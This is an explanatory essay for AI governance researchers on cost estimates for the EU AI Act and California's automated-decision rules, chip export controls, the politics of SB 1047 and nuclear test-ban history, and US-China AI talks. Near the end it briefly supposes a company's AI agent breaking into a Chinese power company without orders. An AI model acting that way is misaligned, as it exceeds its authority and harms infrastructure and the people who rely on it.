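In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of the proposed duties on high-risk AI. They listed the tasks each duty would create, estimated the hours from German government tables, priced the labour, and added purchases and extra staff. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, the total was €29,277, or about 17 percent of the development cost. They expected the total to fall by around 36 percent by 2025, because companies would learn and would do some of the work anyway.

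Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, claimed that the act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. CEPS, the think tank that led the European Commission's study of compliance costs, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had apparently applied the study's 17 percent cost estimate to all AI investment. The act's main duties covered only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 percent of the total. CEPS also objected that Mueller had ignored what companies were already doing to meet such requirements.

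At 17 percent of investment, a cost of €31 billion implies about €182 billion of investment. If 10 percent of that goes to high-risk systems, the cost falls to €3.1 billion, and the 36 percent reduction brings it to about €2 billion. The 10 percent share and the 36 percent reduction are both assumptions, and CEPS was defending its own work. But even if 35 percent of investment were high-risk, the cost after the same reduction would be about €7 billion.

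The study's €29,277 figure also excludes outside legal advice and certification. Certification would add an estimated €16,800 to €23,000 for one system, bringing the compliance cost of a system that needed it to between 27 and 31 percent of its development cost.

The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller put the cost for a small company at up to €400,000. According to a 2022 paper on the website of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, this would cut an average small or mid-sized company's €1 million profit by 40 percent. That is roughly right for the first year if the company has no such system. Spreading the higher set-up cost over five years and adding maintenance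 gives about €137,000 a year, or 14 percent of profits. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), the Commission excluded these costs because, its staff said, most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems. A survey of companies could have tested whether most did.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated total compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million by 2025. The Commission's contractors had estimated €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion for the global industry. The Commission's internal review board rejected the first draft of the assessment. It approved the second, but complained that the report neither clearly justified its cost levels nor gave their sources (European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021)). The duties on high-risk systems have since been postponed,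 so nobody can yet compare these estimates with what companies spend.

### California's automated-decision rules

California's privacy agency wrote rules that give people rights over automated decisions about them and require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity and assess privacy risks. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the costs and benefits of the draft rules, counting only the duties that went beyond existing law (the "regulatory delta").

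For the automated-decision rules, they assumed that a software developer would work four to six hours a day for 60 days at $91.14 an hour, which comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per business. They didn't know how many businesses the rules would affect, so they averaged three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to comply. This gave a first-year cost of $835 million, but the average doesn't show that the cost in the highest scenario is four times the cost in the lowest.

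The California Privacy Protection Agency's August 2024 impact assessment put the cost of the whole package at $3.5 billion in the first year. The only benefit it gave a dollar value was a reduction in cybercrime, projected to reach $66.3 billion in 2036. *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024), a review paid for by the California Chamber of Commerce, found a mistake in the cybercrime figure.

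Losses from corporate data breaches grew 529 percent between 2016 and 2023, to about 6.3 times their original level. Behnke and colleagues divided 529 by eight to get 66 percent a year, then compounded that rate. The correct rate is 30 percent, which compounds to about 6.3 times over seven years. Over the 13 years to 2036, losses would grow about 730-fold at 66 percent a year, but about 30-fold at 30 percent. Correcting all the rates reduced projected cybercrime losses in 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

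The correction alone does not show that the rules cost too much. Behnke and colleagues assumed that victims report only a fifth of their losses, so they multiplied the reported losses by five. They also assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6 percent of the total. With the corrected losses, the prevented losses come to about $5.8 billion, or about $1.2 billion without the multiplier, which Genest and Williams also disputed. The estimated running costs for that year were around $460 million, so the rules would break even on cybercrime alone if they prevented 5 percent of the reported losses.

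They might not prevent even that much. Genest and Williams noted that one study in the assessment's own bibliography found no evidence that strong audit processes led to fewer successful attacks. They also argued that the assessment underestimated costs by leaving out employee benefits, companies based in other states, and the staff needed to make decisions by hand when customers opt out.

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the rules before adopting them, which cut the projected ten-year cost from $10 billion to $4.8 billion, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board Finalizes Long-Awaited ADMT, Risk Assessment Rules*. But the agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the benefits at $282 billion, with annual benefits reaching $111 billion by 2037. The $111 billion is almost exactly what the original $66.3 billion would become after another year of 66 percent growth, so the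 agency appears to have kept the disputed rate.

The statement also gives a cost of $7.8 billion for a less strict alternative, more than for the rules. The agency probably updated the figures for the rules but not for the alternatives. Anyone who compared the three lines could have questioned the discrepancy.

### Who pays, and what buyers do instead

The company that the law charges may not be the one that ends up paying. Economists call the final distribution of a cost its incidence. For example, sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China are subject to a 25 percent fee. If a chip sells for $30,000, Nvidia would have to raise the price to $40,000 to keep $30,000 after the fee. Chinese buyers will pay that if they have no good alternative. If Huawei sells an equally useful chip for $30,000, Nvidia can't raise its price, and its shareholders lose $7,500 on each chip.

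In the second case, the money moves from American shareholders to the US Treasury, so an analysis of total national costs would show almost no net cost. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) quotes the researchers Leiserson and Bryant, who argue that the analysis OMB's regulatory office requires gives little useful guidance on many rules of this kind.

Rules can also change who competes in a market. A fixed cost of €250,000 is 2.5 percent of revenue for a company that earns €10 million a year, and 0.0025 percent for one that earns €10 billion. Large companies may therefore gain from a rule they complain about if it keeps smaller rivals out. Exempting small companies avoids this problem but leaves their products unregulated. The European Commission rejected a full exemption because a small company's software can affect millions of people. It offered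 small companies practical help instead.

Substitution happens when buyers switch to something else. Suppose Washington blocks the sale of 100,000 chips a year that Chinese companies would have bought for $30,000 each. The United States loses less than the $3 billion in sales, because Nvidia no longer has to pay to make those chips. Nvidia may lose very little if other customers are waiting for them. If the ban leads Huawei to sell 40,000 more chips of equal performance, China has only 60,000 fewer.

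The ban could also help Huawei grow. If its extra sales rise by another 20,000 chips a year, the shortfall shrinks to 40,000 in the second year and 20,000 in the third, then disappears in the fourth. After that, China gets more chips each year than it would have without the ban, and by the end of the seventh year it has made up the whole loss. If Huawei's extra sales rise by only 5,000 a year, the yearly shortfall lasts until the thirteenth year.

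The argument over whether chip controls backfire is largely about that growth rate. Limits on chipmaking tools slow it. Beijing's import restrictions give Huawei customers even without an American ban, so an analyst should count only the growth that the ban causes. An economist might compare Huawei's orders before and after sudden changes in US policy, such as the H20 licence requirement that Nvidia faced for a few months in 2025. But factories take years to build, so a few months of data would be weak evidence of long-run effects.

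### What the numbers leave out

Critics object that cost-benefit analysis favours whatever is easy to count. The European Commission's draft gave compliance costs in euros for each application, but listed "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable". California estimated that its automated-decision rules would cost $835 million but counted no benefit from them, because all the benefits it measured in dollars came from reduced cybercrime.

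Officials can also choose to stop putting a dollar value on a policy's benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency did this in January 2026 for the health benefits of its air pollution rules, because it thought the figures suggested too much certainty. Critics accused it of valuing human life at zero. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) defends the agency on the grounds that the Clean Air Act doesn't require it to weigh costs against the value of better health. But the rules' costs still have a dollar value, so they will tend to dominate the public debate.

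Supporters of cost-benefit analysis reply that officials make trade-offs whether or not they write them down. Break-even calculations help when a benefit has no price. California's draft automated-decision rules would have cost about $21 for each of the state's roughly 39 million residents in the first year, and $3 to $6 per resident each year after that. A legislator can judge whether the right to opt out of some automated decisions about jobs or loans is worth that much without anyone putting a price on the right.

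This doesn't fully answer the objection. Some people think a right against discrimination shouldn't depend on its cost, and an average per resident doesn't show who benefits. Estimates of benefits can also be too high, as California's cybercrime estimate was.

### When to ask an economist

A researcher without an economics degree can state the problem, describe the baseline, multiply hours by wages, and calculate what a rule must achieve to break even. They can also find many errors in other people's estimates, such as a cost estimate that includes all AI systems when the rule covers only a tenth of them.

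AI policy research needs economists to estimate how people will respond to a rule, because this requires separating the rule's effects from those of everything else that changes at the same time. Valuing lives or harms to future generations also takes economic training, though the final choice is partly ethical.

Evaluating a model of a whole economy also takes a specialist. Behnke and colleagues used one to estimate the effects of the $3.5 billion direct cost of California's draft, and it projected a $31 billion fall in investment and 98,000 fewer jobs in the first year. Any reader can notice that the fall in investment is about nine times the direct cost and ask why. Behnke and colleagues explain that investment responds to the change in profits, which is proportionally much larger than the change in revenue. Judging whether that ratio is realistic takes someone who has built such a model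 or tested one against what happened after earlier rules.

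## Why do technically sound proposals fail politically?

A rule can have clear legal authority and benefits well above its costs and still fail because the people whose agreement it needs don't want it. Technical solutionism is the belief that a well-designed mechanism can settle what is really a dispute over interests, trust or authority. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) illustrates the mistake with software meant to improve political decisions. Software can only pursue a goal that someone has defined, and defining "better" takes political negotiation, so the software can't replace that negotiation. Similarly, a compute threshold can identify the largest models, but enough people must first agree that governments should regulate them.

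People who design institutions make the same mistake as engineers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that the world already has the technology to deal with climate change, and that vested interests, misinformation and economic structures stand in the way. It then proposes governing AI as a global commons, which needs the consent of the companies and governments that now control AI just as much as a monitoring chip does.

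### California's two bills

In 2024 the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, keep the ability to shut down any copy under their control, and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After late amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

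Newsom gave a technical reason for vetoing SB 1047. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, so a law based on size could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. That suggests the threshold was not the main obstacle to the first bill. A crude threshold is easier to accept when companies that cross it face few requirements, and SB 53 does not require audits or ban release.

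Newsom also had political reasons to prefer the second bill. In his veto message he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and redesigning the threshold would not have changed the state's interest in them. On the day of the veto he announced an expert group to advise the state. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. SB 53 drew on the group's advice, so Newsom could sign a bill that followed recommendations he had asked for. Outsiders can't know which of these reasons mattered most, but a better measure of dangerous models would probably not have saved SB 1047 by itself.

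### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control where companies could build large clusters of AI chips. As Rhodium Group describes it, 18 close allies kept nearly unrestricted access, China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out, and all other countries faced caps and conditions. Large American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. To build freely in the countries with caps, they also had to submit plans for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres.

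The mechanism suited its purpose fairly well, since training a frontier model takes many chips in one place and American companies supply most of them. But it also ranked friendly countries, putting ten members of the European Union in the top group and leaving out the other 17, although the EU is a single market. Rhodium Group thought some of the limits defied market logic and could soon become obsolete. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, attacked the rule as soon as it appeared.

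Rhodium Group noted that the rule's goals overlapped with those of the incoming Trump administration, but in May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. That week Trump was in the Gulf announcing AI projects with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the rule's middle group. The previous administration had published the rule with only a week left in office, so it could not bargain over it or defend it.

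Earlier chip controls had also depended on allies. Chinese factories need engineers to maintain their imported chipmaking machines, so in 2022 Washington made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers. Dutch and Japanese competitors only had to withdraw staff with US passports. The Dutch and Japanese governments later restricted spare parts and upgrades, but in early 2025 they were still refusing to restrict servicing. Their companies argued that Chinese engineers who had trained on the machines would take over the work, and that the companies would no longer see what Chinese factories were doing. Washington had correctly identified a technical weakness, but exploiting it required two other governments to impose costs on their own companies.

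### What held up the test ban

When President Eisenhower began talks on a nuclear test ban in the late 1950s, seismologists had to distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. According to Burns, in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, they found techniques acceptable to most people, then kept trying to reduce an error rate that was already low. Critics could therefore go on arguing that nobody could be certain the Soviet Union wasn't cheating. A reader's comment on *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* draws on Burns but blames engineers' perfectionism for delaying the ban, and names a treaty from almost 40 years after the talks began.

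*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) draws on the negotiating records and interviews with many participants, including Eisenhower. In its more detailed account, the scientists look less like perfectionists. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists agreed on a system for monitoring a test ban. New data then lowered the estimated magnitude of an American underground test from 4.25 to 4.1. Earthquakes are roughly ten times as common for each whole step down the scale, so a drop of 0.15 means about 40 percent more earthquakes (10^0.15 ≈ 1.4) that could be mistaken for such a test. The physicist Albert Latter also worked out how a country could muffle an explosion, and Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly favoured a ban, accepted that Latter was right. The seismologists had new reasons to doubt their system, and hiding those reasons would have been dishonest.

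Washington was also divided. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, doubted that a ban was wise, while the State Department and the president's science advisers leaned towards one. Jacobson and Stein suggest that the government pressed for technical conferences in 1959 because both supporters and opponents of a ban could accept them. At the 1958 conference, American scientists with "very skimpy instructions" had in effect decided how small an explosion the system had to detect. That was a judgement about acceptable risk that senior officials should have made.

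By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over how many inspections each could make on the other's territory every year under a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three, and the United States lowered its demand from between eight and ten to seven. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought five would be enough. Seismologists could estimate how many inspections security required, but not how many the Senate would demand. Senator Hubert Humphrey privately told other delegations that the Senate would never ratify a treaty with only three, and the Soviet side refused to discuss how inspections would work.

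Wiesner may have made an agreement harder to reach. Soviet delegates said he had told one of their scientists that two or three inspections would open the way to a treaty, and American delegates never denied it. When the West asked for more, the Soviet Union accused it of bad faith. The other side may mistake a technical adviser's exchange of views for an offer.

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to a narrower test ban. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could watch for violations with its own instruments, but allowed them underground. Averell Harriman, who led the American negotiators in Moscow, brought scientific advisers but kept them off the negotiating team. He thought experts should point out the dangers and political leaders should decide whether the advantages outweighed them.

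### What experienced people ask

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists a sense of political timing, knowledge of institutions and the ability to accept partial wins among the skills governance work can require. An experienced official would use these skills to question a proposal such as an engineer's plan for a federal agency to collect reports on large training runs and halt unsafe ones.

The official would first ask who has to agree, including people who never attend a negotiation. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Conclusion* observes that bargaining between agencies at home was often more intense than with the other country. For the engineer, the list might include the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies, the developers' allies in each party and several congressional committee chairs, any one of whom can stop a bill that everyone else supports.

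The costs of a halt would fall on a few developers, while the benefits would be spread across the public. Each developer therefore has a strong reason to lobby against it, and few voters have an equally strong reason to lobby for it. The engineer could reduce the developers' resistance by limiting how long a halt can last.

The choice of office matters because its staff decide how much effort the policy gets. In 1961 Kennedy's administration created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had its own scientific advisers. Until then, most of the government's experts on nuclear tests had worked for the Atomic Energy Commission or the Defense Department, whose main job was to maintain military strength. If the engineer's reports went to an agency that mainly promotes American technology exports, halts would probably be rare.

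Opportunities to pass a law may not last long. Support for a nuclear test ban among Americans rose from 20 to 63 percent in three years as fear of radioactive fallout grew. American officials had a draft treaty for some time before Kennedy took office. They couldn't agree to present it, but it was ready for his administration to use. An engineer who wants an AI law should likewise have a draft bill ready before an accident makes Congress want one.

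The official would also want to know what the engineer would settle for. A reporting duty without the power to halt a run would be easier to pass, and the reports could later show whether that power was needed.

Policymakers need technical knowledge as well as political skill. Jacobson and Stein think that Eisenhower and his secretary of state knew too little science to question their advisers well, while Kennedy studied the details until he could. Jacobson and Stein also wanted diplomats to learn more science, because lower-level officials can fail to pass on an important question if they don't understand it.

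### When better instruments helped

*American Foreign Relations* concludes that arms control must be "essentially a political undertaking", but the history it recounts includes strong evidence that technology can help. Satellites and other remote sensors provided information vital to the American–Soviet agreements limiting long-range nuclear weapons. A comment on *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* cites research by Coe and Vaynman that supports the claim that new ways of monitoring have often made agreements possible.

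Satellites helped the United States and the Soviet Union limit missiles because each side could count the other's silos without permission. They didn't first have to agree to admit inspectors, which they had been unable to do. Negotiators discussed using satellites for monitoring as early as 1958, according to a declassified history from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. In 1972 the two countries wrote the method into a treaty limiting missile defences, according to a study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

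Scientists have also been ready when a political opening came. In October 1985 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that his government would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site. An American environmental group was already promoting stations at both countries' sites, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). By May 1986 the scientists were meeting in Moscow to plan a demonstration. The instruments existed before the offer, but using them at the Soviet site required Soviet leaders to give up some secrecy. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles similarly depended on a decision "at the highest level" to allow inspections on Soviet territory, according to The New York Review of Books.

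Better monitoring doesn't help when opponents object to the agreement itself. In 1977 the Soviet Union said it would accept tamper-proof seismic stations and voluntary inspections as part of a complete test ban. Burns writes that the American weapons laboratories, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the energy secretary then killed the effort, arguing that the country needed to keep testing.

Some worries about cheating are sincere. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, warned that if the Soviet Union tested in secret while the United States obeyed a ban, only the Soviets would improve their weapons. The study for SIPRI accepts that most arms control proposals raise genuine concerns of this kind, but says opponents also use them as cover. It suggests judging monitoring by whether an undetected violation would matter militarily. For AI, a treaty limiting training runs to 10^26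 operations could tolerate a hidden run of 10^23 much more easily than one of 10^27. A researcher can ask critics what evidence of compliance they would accept, since better monitoring won't win over those who would accept none.

### Who will use the tool?

*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* suggests stopping "rogue organizations" peacefully with "dead man's switches", which would disable AI chips unless someone kept authorising their use. Whoever controls the authorisation decides which organisations are rogue. A government might design the switch to stop terrorists, and a later one might use it to punish a company for criticism or to pressure an ally in a trade dispute.

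Before they buy chips, foreign governments will consider what else a chip register could be used for. Rhodium Group inferred that the Diffusion Rule was also meant to lock other countries into depending on American AI infrastructure. A register that catches smugglers would support that aim, so a country in the rule's middle group could object to it without wanting to help smugglers.

Proposals for such tools should therefore specify who can give an order, who can refuse or reverse it, and what happens to the records. Engineers can build some of these rules into the hardware, such as Baker and colleagues' proposed requirement that several parties approve a shutdown. Choosing those parties is a political decision, and it may be harder than designing the chip.

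### The same proposals in 2026

The politics of a proposal can change a lot while the technical idea stays the same, as happened with independent audits. Illinois made them compulsory less than two years after Newsom's veto. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

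The accord won support from a president who opposed binding limits on AI because it left out enforcement. A company that dismisses its auditor would break its promise without breaking the law. The signatures could still help a legislator who wants to make audits compulsory, because the companies that signed would find it harder to claim that audits are impractical.

Other rejected ideas have returned in narrower forms. The November 2026 export rule again restricts advanced chip exports to third countries, but only to five of them. The power to block a dangerous release, which companies fought in SB 1047, reappeared in the bill that Anthropic took to Congress. Someone who gave up on these ideas in 2025 because they were politically impossible would have misjudged how long they would stay impossible.

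### When realism achieves too little

People who propose only what officials will accept now can end up with very little. The 1963 treaty, which still allowed underground nuclear tests, is an example. Radioactive fallout had driven public support for a ban, and moving the tests underground removed most of the fallout. Between 1964 and 1998 the United States announced 683 more tests and the Soviet Union 494, by Burns's count. A treaty banning all tests didn't open for signature until 1996.

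The partial ban still benefited people who would have breathed the fallout, and the alternative in 1963 may have been no treaty at all. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubted that the Senate would have ratified the complete ban the United States had proposed. But the compromise also assured the weapons laboratories that underground testing would continue, which strengthened the people most opposed to a full ban.

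A partial win is more useful if it makes the next step easier. SB 53's incident reports and yearly reviews will give legislators evidence if they want to go further. A purely voluntary promise produces neither, and lets officials who oppose regulation say the problem has been dealt with.

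## What do governance researchers need to know about China and national security?

An AI agreement between the United States and China would need the consent of people in Beijing whom few American researchers could name. In May 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. They held the first session in New York in September, and later that month President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expects the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the date of the next session. To contribute to such talks, researchers need to know what Chinese officials mean by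 their terms, who can commit China to an agreement, and how security officials in both countries think.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so English translators have to choose between them. In English, AI safety usually means preventing accidents and unintended behaviour by models, while AI security means protecting models from attack and theft. When Xi spoke about AI to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the English report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), referred to "safety risks". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) had "security risks" under a headline about safety. Both were probably translating *anquan*. An American official might respond to "safety risks" by sending experts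 on loss of control, and to "security risks" by sending experts on hacking. German and Czech also use one word for both ideas, so the ambiguity doesn't mean that Chinese officials are being evasive.

The words around *anquan* often narrow its meaning.

| Phrase | Usual translation | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| *neirong anquan* | Content security | What people can read and post, including banned political material |
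| *wangluo anquan* | Cybersecurity | Attacks on computers and networks |
| *guojia anquan* | National security | Threats to the state, including to Communist Party rule |
| *anquan shengchan* | Workplace safety | Accidents in places such as factories and mines |

China already requires developers to register AI models and test them before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs this system. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* explains that the CAC spent most of the past five years on content security, trying to keep AI from upsetting existing controls on what people see online. An analyst who reads the requirement as "safety testing" might wrongly think Beijing has long been checking models for catastrophic risks.

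The system also covers more than censorship. Over the past two years or so, the CAC and the bodies under it have begun to address psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. In 2025 two of those bodies published a framework that gives significant attention to extreme risks such as loss of human control, and a new working group is now turning parts of it into technical standards. Sheehan translates the group's name as "AI Safety/Security Working Group" because the Chinese word can mean either.

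A researcher who finds *anquan* in a policy document can look at the risks listed beside it, then find the standard that describes the test. If the test questions are about banned political topics, the rule is about content. If the questions check whether a model can help with a cyberattack, the test is closer to the ones American evaluators run.

### Who can commit China

Sheehan wrote his guide to Chinese AI policy after the May announcement, to help Americans work out whom to talk to. He matches the main government bodies to the subjects they handle.

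| Body | Role in AI policy | Subject to raise with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules | Mandatory testing of frontier models |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinates the ministries and leads the plan to spread AI through the economy | AI policy as a whole |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises top leaders on science and funds major projects | Where AI research is heading |
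| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses and does technical work for the CAC's rules | Applications and industry standards |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads diplomacy on AI | International governance |

Researchers need to look beyond the organisation chart of ministries, because the Communist Party holds the real power, through its own commissions or through committees inside state bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) doubles as the office of a Party commission chaired by Xi's chief of staff, so it has direct access to the top leadership. But Sheehan doesn't think it has much experience of discussing technical rules with foreign officials. He finds this problem throughout the system, where the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and the people with power often have little experience of foreigners or little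 wish to meet them.

Names can also mislead. The China AI Safety and Development Association is an association of existing organisations, though its name suggests a counterpart to the UK AI Security Institute. Chinese experts who cared about safety had pressed for an institute in 2024, partly so that China could join an international network of such institutes. Sheehan says it is unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members.

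The experts had some influence, then, but they didn't make the decision. The same distinction applies to a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, where prominent Chinese academics opposed calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report, quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, as putting development first. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. The headline "China rejects a slowdown" would misrepresent advisers' views as a state decision.

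Knowing how the Chinese system works can help people predict it. Sheehan named Vice Premier He Lifeng as Bessent's most logical counterpart, and He Lifeng led the Chinese side of the AI dialogue in September, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which carries a Chinese state television report. The prediction was fairly safe, because He Lifeng already handled economic talks with Bessent. It was still useful, since the Foreign Ministry had led the Chinese delegation at an AI dialogue in 2024. Moving the subject to the trade channel means that officials who bargain over tariffs also handle AI risk.

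Someone who read only English could have missed this. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the same Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing without naming either leader. Its headline also suggests that the two countries had never discussed AI before, but the ministry was describing the first AI dialogue within the trade talks.

Sheehan calls parts of his map informed speculation, because outsiders can't easily see rivalries inside the Chinese government. He also points out that China will choose its own delegation.

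### Telling aims from rhetoric

The ministries, the CAC and the NDRC have issued most of China's binding AI rules, while the State Council, the government's cabinet, has issued the country's major development plans. A phrase in a leader's speech may show the direction of policy, but a document that gives a named body a task, a deadline or money is a firmer sign of official aims. For example, the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy assigned the NDRC to carry it out.

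Xi's phrase "a constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability" is harder to interpret. In arms control, strategic stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. In Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting, the phrase describes the relationship as a whole, including trade. A nuclear specialist could mistake it for an offer to negotiate about weapons.

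American statements need the same scrutiny. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after the September summit. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Caixin on what the dialogue should cover next, still used the ordinary Chinese term for AI. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an agreement that used the word could leave doubt about whether it covered today's models.

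The American and Chinese accounts differ most on military AI. On 20 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to a "major military operation". The first phrase covers far more, since an army makes thousands of small decisions in every operation. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither version appears in any written statement from the talks. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems.

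A careful analyst would therefore write that Bessent described such an agreement, but would not yet cite it as a Chinese commitment. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower and clearer pledge to leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to humans.

### How security officials think

Governments classify information according to how much damage its release could do. The United States has three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. To read a classified document, a person needs a security clearance at the right level and a reason to see it. An agency or contractor has to sponsor the application, and investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel. Many people with access must also submit their later writing for official review before publishing it.

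An official may know from a secret report that a proposal won't work but be unable to tell a researcher outside government why. A security clearance would let the researcher hear the reason, but not cite the secret evidence in a public paper. Secrecy can also protect a weak argument, so researchers should still ask officials what public evidence supports their claims.

Intelligence analysts try to separate how probable something is from how good their evidence is. In American intelligence reports, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent, and analysts state their confidence separately. They can judge something likely with low confidence if it fits the facts but they have only one poor source for it.

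Analysts also ask whether their sources are independent. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that China has a hidden data centre for training AI, and an informant reports that it does. Informants like this one report a site 70 percent of the time when it exists and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. The probability rises to (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 64 percent. A second, independent report of the same quality raises it to about 92 percent. If the second informant merely heard the story from the first, it stays at 64 percent. Similarly, a policy paper that cites three news articles based on one anonymous official has only one source for the claim.

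Deterrence means persuading an opponent that an attack would do it more harm than good. The opponent must also believe that it will be safe if it holds back, because a country that expects to be attacked anyway has less reason to wait. Someone who recommends racing for a decisive lead in AI should therefore consider what China might do if it saw that lead coming. Escalation is a series of responses, each stronger than the last, often because one side has misread the other.

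AI could make misreading more likely by shortening the time for decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it act faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Governance researchers could write some, such as one in which software on a warship identifies a drone as an attacker and recommends firing within 20 seconds. The officer who approves the shot is "involved" but has no time to check the identification. A useful rule would have to specify how much time and information the officer must have.

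If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without orders, Washington could use the planned incident channel to tell Beijing that no one had ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so Beijing would want evidence, such as the agent's records. Sharing those records could expose the company's secrets.

A researcher also needs to know each agency's purpose. When a US company applies to export a sensitive chip, the Commerce Department handles the licence, and the Defense, State and Energy departments can review it. Defence officials ask mainly what the chip could do for a foreign military, while Commerce officials also hear from companies that would lose sales. But an agency's purpose doesn't always predict its position. Treasury Secretary Bessent had spoken of differences between his department and Commerce over AI chips,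 then played them down. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Treasury and State departments helped draft the new chip restrictions announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing therefore had to discuss AI risks with a department that had just helped tighten controls against it.

### Fewer Americans in China

Fewer Americans now study in China, where they could learn all this. *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), a working group report from the US-China Education Trust (USCET), estimates that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year study there, down from 11,000 in 2019. Most of those who still go are undergraduates on short programmes. The report predicts a critical shortage of experts with experience in China within a decade, as today's specialists retire.

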